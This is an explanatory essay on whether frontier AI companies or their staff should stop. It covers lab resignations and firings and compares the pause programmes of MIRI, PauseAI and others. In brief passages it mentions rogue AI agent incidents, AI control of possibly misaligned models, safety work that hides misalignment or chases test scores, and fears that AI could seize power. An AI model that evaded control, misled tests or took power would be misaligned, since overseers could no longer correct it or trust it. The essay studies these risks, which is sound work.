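An early trial stop would be useful even if no rival followed. The company would learn which teams can stop without disrupting the rest, how quickly outsiders can confirm that they have stopped, and whether its investors will tolerate the delay. If it cannot stop for three months while its models are still fairly safe and its staff can work on products instead, there is little reason to expect it to stop when the next model could be worth more than everything it has sold before.

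## Is it wrong to work on frontier AI at all?

Alexander and most of his critics argue about whether humanity is more likely to survive if the careful companies stop. Some people refuse to build frontier AI because they think the work itself is wrong, much as it is wrong to help with a robbery that will go ahead without you. Someone with this view could quit even if they accept that quitting will change nothing.

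A moral view is deontological if it holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best available result. Alexander says that one view that could make sense of SURA, the demand to stop regardless of what rivals do, is that racing is evil in itself. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist but thinks the description roughly fits. He starts from the simpler idea that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue.

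The argument for refusal is that frontier AI may kill people who never agreed to the risk, and that contributing to this is wrong even if others would do the same work anyway. On this view, anyone who stays at a frontier lab is contributing and should leave.

### A risk nobody agreed to

Some people who work on frontier AI think it may kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

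A researcher who sincerely thinks the chance is one in a million may be badly mistaken, but is not knowingly gambling with anyone's life. The argument therefore applies most strongly to staff who take the danger seriously. If it persuaded all of them to leave, the labs would be left with the people who worry least, the outcome Alexander fears.

The complaint about consent is central to MIRI's public case. Its chief executive, quoted in *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), said of superintelligence that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it." That is true, but people routinely impose risks on strangers without asking them, as when planes fly over houses. Societies usually allow this when the risk is small, the people exposed to it share the benefits, and a public authority sets the limits. On Hubinger's estimate, the risk from frontier AI is far too large to meet the first condition.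 Frontier AI may meet the second if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases.

The third is harder to judge. The US government knows roughly what the labs are doing and wants them to continue, which amounts to a kind of permission. But people in Kenya or Brazil would die too, and they have no vote in American elections.

A defender of the labs can reply that people with incurable diseases never agreed to a delay. Some of them would gladly accept a 10% risk of death for a good chance of a cure. But they can accept that risk only for themselves, not for their neighbours' children. Most people also think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to invent a medicine in time. The complaint about consent still holds if the risk is anywhere near what insiders say it is.

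People can't agree to a risk that nobody has explained to them. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res (2026), complains that Amodei changed the subject when Anderson Cooper asked him in a September interview whether AI could kill all humans. Soares is not confident about whether it is moral to build superintelligence if you think you can do it more safely than the competition, though he is confident that anyone who tries must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. This demands less than refusing to build it, but a lab can't meet the demand merely by being somewhat safer than its rivals.

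### If someone else would take the job

When a researcher turns down a job at OpenAI, the company hires the next candidate, and the model is probably ready on nearly the same day. If that candidate would do 95% as much, refusing removes only 5% of the work the researcher would have done. The replacement may also care less about safety.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. If only the consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions, as opposed to what others do if we stand aside.

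A firing squad is a starker example. Ten soldiers shoot an innocent prisoner, and each can truthfully say that the other nine would have killed him. If that excused one soldier, it would excuse all ten, and nobody would have done anything wrong. So "someone else would have done it" can't be a complete excuse, although it is a reason for a researcher to expect little from a single resignation.

A lab that loses one researcher can recruit another, but it would struggle to replace half its staff. In a 2026 online debate among safety researchers about leaving the labs, one participant warned that within 3 to 24 months a threat to leave would give employees no leverage, because the companies would no longer need more people. If so, the strategic case for a walkout is strongest now and will weaken, while the moral case for refusing would stay the same because it doesn't depend on how hard the staff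 are to replace.

### Lesser evils

A lab employee can also argue that the work is bad but that it would be worse to leave it to worse people. The employee is then claiming not only that someone else would take the job, but also that the replacement would do it less well. The race to the top is one reason to believe the same about a whole company.

In the reply to Vitalik that Pace quotes, Alexander gave several comparisons besides nuclear disarmament. He thinks both major American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not want good citizens to stop donating to them. He thinks war is evil but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He hates Twitter but stays on it, because if honest people left, bad people would dominate the public square.

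Pace offers other comparisons that he thinks fit better. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government. A group of citizens arms itself too, planning to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government foils the cartels, Pace asks, should it reward the citizens or arrest them as well? In another, a social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and some people build an equally deadly competitor, intending to make it safe once everybody has joined.

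In each of Pace's stories, the supposed lesser evil is preparing the harm it wants to prevent. That is a fair criticism of Alexander's comparisons. If something goes wrong, a careful lab's model might wipe out every country, including the lab's own, which is not a risk with the weapons Ukraine's soldiers use to defend people against an invader.

But in the Mexican story, a government can arrest both militias and has already stopped one of them, whereas Alexander is asking what to do when nobody has stopped either. A member of the citizens' militia who deserts while the cartels are marching on the capital may only be helping them take over the country.

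Pace's final comparison is closest to an employee's real choice. In it, an employee's company used to work on AI safety while its competitor was building a doomsday device. Now the company is building one too, because its people are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety". The employee can stay, or quit and condemn both companies. Most readers will want to quit, but largely because the company is only "slightly" smarter. If it would halve the chance of doomsday, the choice would be much harder.

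The lesser-evil defence can therefore succeed, but only for someone whose company is much safer than its rivals and who has no better way to reduce the danger. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then using its lead to work on alignment. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month and doubts that Anthropic can make enough use of it. Employees also have more choices than Alexander's soldiers do. They can work for an evaluator or campaign for a treaty without letting a rival win the race.

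### When everyone is the careful one

Vitalik objects that any group convinced of its own virtue could adopt Alexander's plan. His objection relies on the test behind the golden rule and Kant's categorical imperative, which is roughly whether the world would be better if everyone acted as you propose to. Vitalik says he learned from Alexander to apply this test to politics.

In an earlier essay, Alexander praised "asymmetric weapons", methods that work better for people who are right. Logical debate is one, because in good conditions the people with the truth on their side can present stronger evidence. Violence is symmetric because it works just as well for bad people. By this standard, racing to superintelligence is also a symmetric weapon, since chips and algorithms work equally well for any developer who feels sure of being the good one. Vitalik calls the plan the exact opposite of the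 ideals he admired. He suspects that in an ordinary conflict both sides have about equally good grounds for thinking they are right.

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team, wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that when employees think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead becomes an altruistic goal and compromises on safety get easier to justify. By this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Zarkesh left in about August 2026, partly because of lost confidence that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. This is one former employee's interpretation, though it fits Anthropic's decision in February to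 withdraw its promise to stop unilaterally.

Alexander answers that a mutual pause is still his first choice, ahead of a race. This does not fully answer Vitalik, because every lab could also adopt the rule "seek an agreement, and race if you can't get one". Amodei and Hassabis both favoured a joint pause in January and kept building. Without a standard for how hard a developer must try before giving up on an agreement, each can sincerely say that it tried. Soares's demand that developers do everything in their power is a strict standard of this kind.

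Vitalik's test has its own weakness. The golden rule is a good guide among people who mostly follow it, but a much worse one in a contest with people who don't. The world would be much safer if everyone refused to race, but people who dismiss the danger will race anyway, and they will have the frontier to themselves if only careful people refuse.

### Whether safety staff contribute

People who train frontier models obviously contribute to them, but it is less clear what to think of people whose job is to make the models safe. Carlsmith, for example, left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A model with a better character may be less likely to harm anyone, but it is also a better product.

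The size of the stakes can be a reason either to refuse frontier AI work or to do it. If a lab of 5,000 people raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, then in a world of 8 billion that is 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 for each employee. But a safety researcher who lowered the chance of extinction by two in a million would save 16,000 lives in expectation. Someone who judges by consequences can subtract one figure from the other, but a strict refuser would say that the lives saved don't excuse the harm, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient because he has saved many others.

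Much of the online debate about leaving the labs concerned "warning shots", accidents serious enough to alarm people but not to wipe them out. Some people thought safety researchers should leave because their work prevents such accidents, and the public may not support a pause until one happens. The head of a programme that trains safety researchers, many of whom go on to work at labs, disagreed, arguing that the next accident might kill people, that careless companies would cause accidents anyway, and that a pause would be less useful without well-trained researchers and models fit to help them. A member of OpenAI's alignment team distrusted any plan to make things worse now in order to make them better later, because people who try this usually just make things worse.

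Others replied that causing an accident is different from declining to prevent one. One participant asked whether you should rescue a serial killer hanging from a cliff if you thought he had a 70% chance of killing at least ten more people. Even so, the argument is hard to reconcile with refusing to work at a lab on moral grounds, because a person who objects to labs risking strangers' lives can hardly be comfortable hoping that some strangers get hurt as a lesson.

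A better argument for leaving is that some safety work hides the danger. If researchers train away the visible symptoms of misalignment without fixing the cause, the lab can sell the model while the public is falsely reassured. One participant believed that commercial progress would have halted if alignment researchers had refused to patch the early chatbots. Another thought the companies would have found less responsible people to do it.

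The participants looked to Musk's xAI for evidence of what safety staff are worth to a company. xAI has few alignment researchers, and its chatbot Grok has relatively few users and has had embarrassing failures, including an episode in which it called itself "MechaHitler". But Grok was neither the first chatbot nor the best, so its weak sales are not much evidence.

It matters, then, what work a safety researcher does. Training a model until it passes its alignment tests may help sales a great deal and conceal a problem, whereas keeping records of its behaviour for an independent auditor to read does little for sales and makes problems harder to hide. One participant thought a researcher should leave and blow the whistle if the job had become getting good scores while ignoring clear signs of misalignment, or if the company was covering up an accident. Researchers also have a practical reason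 to stay, since few employers outside the labs can pay for the most exciting experiments, which another participant estimated at tens of millions of dollars per attempt.

Joe Benton took a middle course when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and he thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as bad as the Hugging Face break-in. At METR, he can still use what he knows about testing models without helping a lab sell them.

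Contributing to a lab's work can't by itself decide who has to quit, because by a strict enough standard almost everyone contributes. A very strict refuser might say that METR's staff contribute because METR's approval makes the labs look more trustworthy, but by that standard so do millions of customers, whose payments help fund the next training run. How much a job adds to the danger and how much it reduces it must also matter. By that measure, many safety jobs are defensible, while most capabilities jobs are hard to defend for anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate.

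### A resignation four days before Amodei's essay

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. His seven posts had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). According to The Next Web, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, and he did not think private companies should decide alone to develop such abilities. He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

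Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Although he still holds equity in OpenAI, giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he is right about the danger. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His resignation therefore gave outsiders testimony about what researchers believe, but no new misconduct to investigate.

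Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept his job. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". People who share an estimate of the risk can evidently reach opposite conclusions about whether to stay, so a better estimate would not settle the moral question.

TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* recounts that Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September, after Coxon's posts and a warning to the BBC. The resignation may have hurried him, but he had already signed the employees' petition in July, so he might well have written the essay anyway.

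Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

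All this came from publicity, since nobody has reported that losing Coxon slowed Anthropic's training. Publicity on that scale is rare. By paddo's count, the posts got 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI, where he had led alignment work. A researcher who quits hoping for similar results is likely to achieve far less.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

People who stay at a lab to improve it depend on being able to disagree with it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026, raised doubts about how safely employees can do so. The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, believed in OpenAI's mission and wanted to keep their jobs. They had not refused to work on frontier AI.

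OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish specifics.

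Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and he objected that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking to the press.

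Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have been doing his job and still have broken a rule, especially as the letter says OpenAI was writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. Unless OpenAI publishes its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it punished dissent or carelessness. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff may become more cautious, because they don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong. Wang warned them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

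Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work, and its November agreements with evaluators included METR, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

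## Where MIRI, PauseAI and lab-engaged critics stand

Whether critics work with the labs or protest outside them is an unreliable guide to what they want. AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reports that about a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on 19 November 2026, the day the company went public. The protesters did not necessarily want Anthropic to shut down regardless of what its rivals did, and the safety researchers inside may not have opposed stopping. The best-known campaign groups direct their main demand at governments, and some people who advise or work for the labs are readier than MIRI to see the United States stop first.

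The same group can demand very different things of a government and a company. A government can stop every lab in its territory on the same day, so no lab loses ground to a domestic rival by obeying, while a company can only stop itself. A group can therefore ask Congress for a halt but ask Anthropic only to support one.

### MIRI's halt and its fallback

MIRI worked mainly on technical alignment research for most of its history, but by 2024 it had shifted its priorities to policy and communications. It said that year that its new objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It also noted that policymakers deal mostly in compromise. This is awkward for MIRI, because a treaty that stopped half of the world's frontier projects would let the other half continue.

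Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out MIRI's reasoning in five steps:

1. AI can go well beyond human ability.
2. A superintelligence would very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals would very likely be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy can prevent this.

Amodei mostly disputes the third step, since he thinks developers who make the right choices can keep the risk very small. The fifth step is easy to overlook because MIRI is known for pessimism. MIRI is pessimistic about aligning superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but it thinks governments could still stop companies from building it.

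In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same case for a general audience. Their argument is about building superintelligence with present knowledge, although the title sounds like a claim that it can never be safe. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the book's online companion, is likewise meant to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions". A year after the book's publication, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) recalled in a post of the same name that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon.

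For MIRI's current policy, the most useful document is from April 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI:

- **Light-Touch.** Governments leave most decisions to the companies, as they were doing at the time. MIRI objects that this does nothing to prevent loss of control, and that openly released models would help terrorists build biological weapons.
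- **US National Project.** The US government takes some control of development and tries to reach superintelligence before anyone else. MIRI expects other powers to respond with sabotage or war. Even if the United States won, MIRI thinks the AI systems would end up with the power.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries hold one another back by threatening to wreck advanced projects. They would have to spot each project before it became dangerous, and the attacks could start a war.
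- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the means to monitor AI development and shut it down, and then probably use them.

MIRI concludes, partly by elimination, that a global halt is the only sufficient response. The reliance on elimination is a weakness because Amodei's November plan doesn't match any of the three options MIRI rejects. The plan's mandatory testing, waiting periods and government power to block training go well beyond a light touch, but private companies would still build the systems. MIRI would presumably answer that the companies would still reach superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it. That may be true, but it rests on a forecast about alignment research, and ruling out the other options doesn't support that forecast.

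If a halt is politically impossible for now, MIRI wants governments to start by building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that a halt would require. Countries could build it without agreeing that they will ever need it. MIRI thinks this should be uncontroversial, since few people would say that humanity shouldn't be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology.

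This fallback is close to what employees of the labs have requested. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world may need "the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier. Ilya Sutskever, a signatory, commented that the effort would work only if it was international, and warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. The signatories and MIRI disagree about how likely the world is to need these tools, but a reliable way to count chips would be useful to both.

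An off switch would also give a great deal of power to whoever controls it. MIRI concedes that any safe path requires that fewer parties control the direction of AI. It considers the danger of a lasting tyranny relatively low if countries build the switch together, but more severe if they attempt a halt after a US project has given one side a decisive advantage.

### Who goes first, and who builds in the end

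MIRI's April summary allows for a short pause in the United States alone, as leverage for a global one, if the US government is confident that other countries' technology is not yet a threat. MIRI thinks an international pause would probably be safer and easier to achieve politically. Yudkowsky took a similar position in 2023, when he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium but accepted that it might start in America, provided China could see that America was not seeking an advantage.

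MIRI's domestic pause is short and is meant to get other countries to join. This differs from the third plank that Alexander attributes to SURA, that a country should restrict AI even if it expects China to continue developing it.

Handing the technology to an international body would not satisfy MIRI either, because it cares less about who builds superintelligence than about whether the builders know how to control it. In a September post, MIRI (2025) considered a single frontier project under tight international control, with all other development banned, and judged that by far the most likely result was that everyone would die. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could also lead to one supervised project, but only after alignment research had succeeded.

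### What MIRI asks of a company

The April summary calls on governments to restrain the labs and does not demand that any company stop alone. Yudkowsky would like every developer shut down, and he too wants this done by law. He told the New York Times, as The Decoder reported, that his book would be a success if it helped to bring about an effective treaty, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". A voluntary closure by Anthropic would presumably fall short of his goal.

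The Decoder took Yudkowsky to mean that model evaluations and interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, are distractions from a shutdown. MIRI's governance team sees more value in partial measures. It would regard a law that only required companies to register their AI chips as part of the off switch. By Yudkowsky's measure, the law would not count as a success, though he could still vote for it. The two views are compatible as long as nobody treats the first step as sufficient, but there is a real risk that politicians eager to say they have dealt with a problem will do so.

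Soares asks the people who run labs to do everything they can to end the race. A chief executive could begin by telling the public plainly how large the danger is and lobbying for a treaty, neither of which requires cancelling a training run.

The April summary offers no advice on whether to take a job at a lab. Other supporters of stopping are blunter. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls joining frontier capabilities research "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make", at least while nobody has an ironclad way to align the result. It is almost as critical of safety jobs, arguing that even if a lab never forces safety researchers to work on capabilities, most of the safety work labs do "enables or excuses continued scaling" without touching the hard problems. MIRI's case for a treaty does not need such a strong claim,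 because a government could halt frontier development without anyone first deciding whether lab employees were wrong to take their jobs.

### MIRI and the pacing proposals

MIRI treated the events of 2026 as an opportunity. "The global conversation on AI has begun," it wrote that autumn, citing Coxon's resignation, the calls for a slowdown from chief executives and employees, and the series of incidents with rogue AI agents. On 13 October it updated a memo of Chinese government statements, intended to show that China has signalled a willingness to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017. The memo is useful evidence against the claim that China won't even talk, but official statements can't settle the harder question of whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

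Pacing alone falls short of the standard MIRI set in April, because under Amodei's plan the labs would still move towards superintelligence, but more slowly. Embedded evaluators and limits on research computing would help with an off switch, though, so a MIRI supporter could vote for both measures without contradiction and still say they are far from enough.

In November MIRI took its case to the public with an advertising campaign, including a video for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. rcc approved of the effort but thought the video would persuade few newcomers, because it never defines superintelligence or explains why superintelligence would kill anyone. rcc also guessed that viewers might confuse the word with Donald Trump's new name for AI in general. Viewers who did so might reject the campaign because they thought MIRI wanted to ban chatbots, which it has not proposed.

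### What PauseAI would ban

PauseAI is a volunteer movement that Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023. According to Longterm Wiki, Maxime Fournes now runs it and Meindertsma chairs the board. The movement wants a pause on training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

PauseAI (2025), in the February version of its proposal, would have a treaty cover any general model that meets one of three tests:

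- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- its training takes more than 10^25 operations
- its developers expect it to score above 86% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam

PauseAI would ban training any model that exceeds one of three limits unless its safety could be guaranteed. The limit on operations is ten times as high as the one in MIRI's draft treaty and a tenth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. But the limit on exam scores makes the ban much wider than this comparison suggests. GPT-4 scored about 86% on the exam in 2023, and much smaller and cheaper models have since done better, so the ban could cover a model that is well under the other two limits.

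PauseAI also wants an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve smaller training runs, starting at perhaps a billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so training a billion-parameter model on a trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10^21 operations. The developer would need the agency's approval under PauseAI's proposal but could proceed unmonitored under the MIRI draft, which exempts runs below 10^22 operations. PauseAI's oversight would therefore begin with smaller runs than MIRI's, although the MIRI draft prohibits training at a lower level of computation than PauseAI does.

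Under PauseAI's separate rules for release, developers could deploy a model only after independent testers found no dangerous capabilities, though PauseAI warns against relying entirely on such tests. It lists chip tracking, energy monitoring, inspections, financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers as ways to detect secret training. It would also restrict the publication of more efficient training methods and limit hardware improvements because, like Scher and colleagues, it worries that a dangerous model might otherwise become cheap enough to train at home.

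PauseAI also proposes two measures with wider appeal: banning training on copyrighted material and making developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models. An artist who has never worried about extinction might support the first. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm, but only when they fail to take reasonable care, a limit that PauseAI's wording doesn't include.

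### How the proposal changed

In October 2024 PauseAI (2024) was still asking for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the threshold used in the 2023 open letter. By February its headline demand no longer mentioned GPT-4, but the limits on parameters and operations were unchanged, and the new exam-score limit was almost exactly GPT-4's own score.

Its treaty proposal changed more. The 2024 version called for every member of the United Nations to sign. The 2025 version still sought support from all countries, but it stressed that the United States and China were crucial, that ordinary treaties take too long, and that no single country should be able to veto the process. MIRI's draft instead gives the United States and China a veto each. A veto might stop the new agency from acting when it most needs to, but without one, neither government seems likely to let other countries decide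 what its companies may train.

By April 2026 PauseAI had added a different kind of veto, which would let a large enough coalition of countries block the deployment of a superhuman AI system even if it was safe (PauseAI, 2026). The countries could object, for example, to the system's instructions or to the values its developers had given it.

PauseAI and MIRI differ on how a halt should end. Suppose researchers one day show convincingly that they can align a superintelligence, and the United States wants to deploy one that would manage much of the world economy. This would meet MIRI's main condition, which is enough understanding to build such systems safely. Under PauseAI's terms, countries that feared living under an American superintelligence could still refuse. That would give people in Kenya or Brazil a say over the technology, which they lack now. But the countries with the most to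 lose might never agree, and each year of refusal would delay the cures and other benefits that a safe system could bring.

PauseAI calls for a temporary pause, but says that if alignment turns out to be impossible, nobody should ever train the systems the pause covers.

### Does PauseAI want one company to stop?

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says, "We do not expect any single company to pause." The reason it gives is that the first company to build a new AI can make a great deal of money. PauseAI does not expect a single country to pause either, so it wants an international agreement.

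The February proposal seems to contradict this when it says that individual countries "can and should" pause now, especially the United States, or California in particular. The two statements are consistent if one is about what countries should do and the other about what they are likely to do. PauseAI also distinguishes a short pause from a long one. It thinks a country could start a pause alone but could not be expected to give up its advantage for long while others raced ahead.

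Nearly all the leading American labs are in California, so a state law could stop OpenAI and Anthropic together, without either having to trust the other. This is very different from asking Anthropic to shut down alone and hope that others follow. But the law would do nothing about Chinese labs, and a company might move some of its training to another state, so the pause would last only if other governments joined.

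Alexander's label therefore does not fit PauseAI's official policy, though it may fit some of its members. PauseAI demands that governments stop the companies. In its February proposal, it does not ask companies to stop on their own or say whether they should keep training until the law is in place. A lab executive who supports PauseAI's treaty could in principle meet the proposal's demands while still competing, though many people at PauseAI's protests would probably object.

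### PauseAI US, Stop AI and ControlAI

PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore. She also asks for an international treaty to pause frontier development, and says governments could arrange the treaty and the pause in many ways. She would like a body such as the United Nations to oversee the treaty, but thinks a deal between the United States and China alone would be an improvement, because it would reduce the pressure to build recklessly and give other countries something to join.

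On policy, PauseAI US differs from PauseAI Global mainly in being less particular about the details. Elmore is harsher about individuals and has argued that nobody should work for the labs. A reader who knows PauseAI only through these arguments could easily mistake resignations for the movement's main demand.

Stop AI is a smaller protest group known for civil disobedience, including blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. It wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, so unlike PauseAI, it doesn't need to set a condition for ending the ban. Its posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) found this blunt message clearer than the careful statements of safety researchers. People sometimes confuse Stop AI with Stop The AI Race, whose pledge would allow a lab that signed it today to continue training.

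ControlAI campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligent AI. Its website, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with the warning that experts consider the risk comparable to nuclear war. The group's main demand is narrower than PauseAI's, which covers all of the most powerful general models. A lab could endorse ControlAI's demand, or the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, and keep training larger models.

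### The AI Futures Project would have America stop first

The AI Futures Project spends much of its time responding to the labs' proposals in detail. It supports much of what Amodei wants, including risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, as well as a government power to block dangerous training. Someone might therefore group it with the reformers.

Its overall aim is much closer to MIRI's. Lifland writes that the main goal should be to prevent anyone from developing AI that could threaten human existence until people know "with high confidence" how to do it safely. He proposes an early American pause followed by an agreement with China, and would accept either his own group's Plan A or the MIRI draft, which he calls Plan S.

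Lifland is more willing than MIRI to have the United States pause first. MIRI's governance team would accept such a pause only if the United States was confident that foreign systems weren't yet dangerous. Lifland's pause would save months if it led China to negotiate, but a rival might instead see it as a chance to catch up.

Lifland directs most of these demands at the US government. In the meantime, he wants more modest things from the labs, such as waiting periods. He does not say that Anthropic must stop before the government acts. A reader could mistake him for a supporter of gentle pacing from his comments on waiting periods alone, or for a PauseAI campaigner from his views on what the United States should do.

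### Carlsmith, METR and Redwood Research

Carlsmith works at Anthropic but thinks the world should be able to stop frontier AI development. He says safe development depends on being able to make new capabilities safe, judge how dangerous a particular step would be, and hold back when necessary. His March 2026 essay focuses on the last of these. He wants society to build the capacity for restraint without committing in advance to a halt of a particular length.

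His three abilities also help explain what METR does. Its reviews of Anthropic have mostly concerned the second, judging the danger. They check whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions, which reformers, supporters of threshold pauses and treaty negotiators would all need. The reviews have found some of Anthropic's risks low, but METR could still see reason to slow down, because the next few models could pose a high risk even if a finished one does not.

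Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote one of METR's reviews, gives his personal view in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026). He thinks superintelligence may arrive around early 2028 if nothing slows it. His main evidence is METR's report on how fast Anthropic's research has accelerated. He cites a comparison by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who pointed out that this speed-up is ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario many people considered extreme, which does not reach the same level until about March 2027.

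Jurkovic concludes that avoiding catastrophe may well require aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months, unless the leading company solves alignment during an extremely fast acceleration. He recommends three campaigns for people without technical skills: pressing the labs to slow down without waiting for any government, lobbying California for a law or an executive order, and lobbying Washington if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in happens within six months. He complains that most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that can't produce results in time.

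A treaty of the kind MIRI and PauseAI want would probably be among the slower plans, but a pact between labs has its own problems. Competition law may block it, Chinese companies would be outside it, and a lab that broke it would face little more than embarrassment. Jurkovic's advice to technical people partly addresses these problems. He wants outside researchers to measure AI progress, the automation of research and how labs divide their computing power, because nobody could verify a pause without those measurements. He also wants some people to keep working on alignment in case the pause never happens.

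Redwood Research works on what it calls AI control, which means getting useful work from a model that might be misaligned while preventing it from doing serious harm. The techniques are most obviously useful to a lab that intends to keep building. But Plan A would also need them, since it relies on research by huge numbers of AIs that people could not fully trust. Working on control is therefore weak evidence of whether someone wants a halt.

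Wennerberg quotes Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, as seeing perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI will have ended normal life for the reader, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. Someone who shares that estimate could reasonably campaign for a treaty or spend the year improving safeguards at the company most likely to need them, because the estimate doesn't imply a particular policy.

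### Five programmes compared

The six questions are easiest to answer for groups and writers that have set out a full programme. This section includes Irving's proposal because, unlike the others, it starts with a company.

| Question | MIRI | PauseAI | AI Futures Project | Carlsmith | Irving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Frontier AI development; specialised AI continues | Training of the most powerful general models | AI research and development | Frontier capabilities, when safety requires it | One lab's frontier training, and perhaps its other capabilities research |
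| What triggers it? | A decision by governments, preferably before a disaster | Nothing further; it should start now | Nothing further; it should start as soon as possible | A judgement that the next step is too dangerous | The lab's own decision |
| Who else must stop? | All countries; a short US pause could come first | All countries, if the pause is to last | China, through a deal made after the US pause begins | Other labs and countries, for more than a brief pause | Rival labs, or the first lab resumes |
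| Who enforces it? | Governments, under an international agreement | An international agency | The US government, then the parties to a deal | National regulators, and international inspectors if countries agree | The lab itself |
| What ends it? | Enough understanding to build safely | Safety and democratic control | High confidence in safety, or failed talks with China | The point at which more delay does more harm than good | Rivals' failure to follow |
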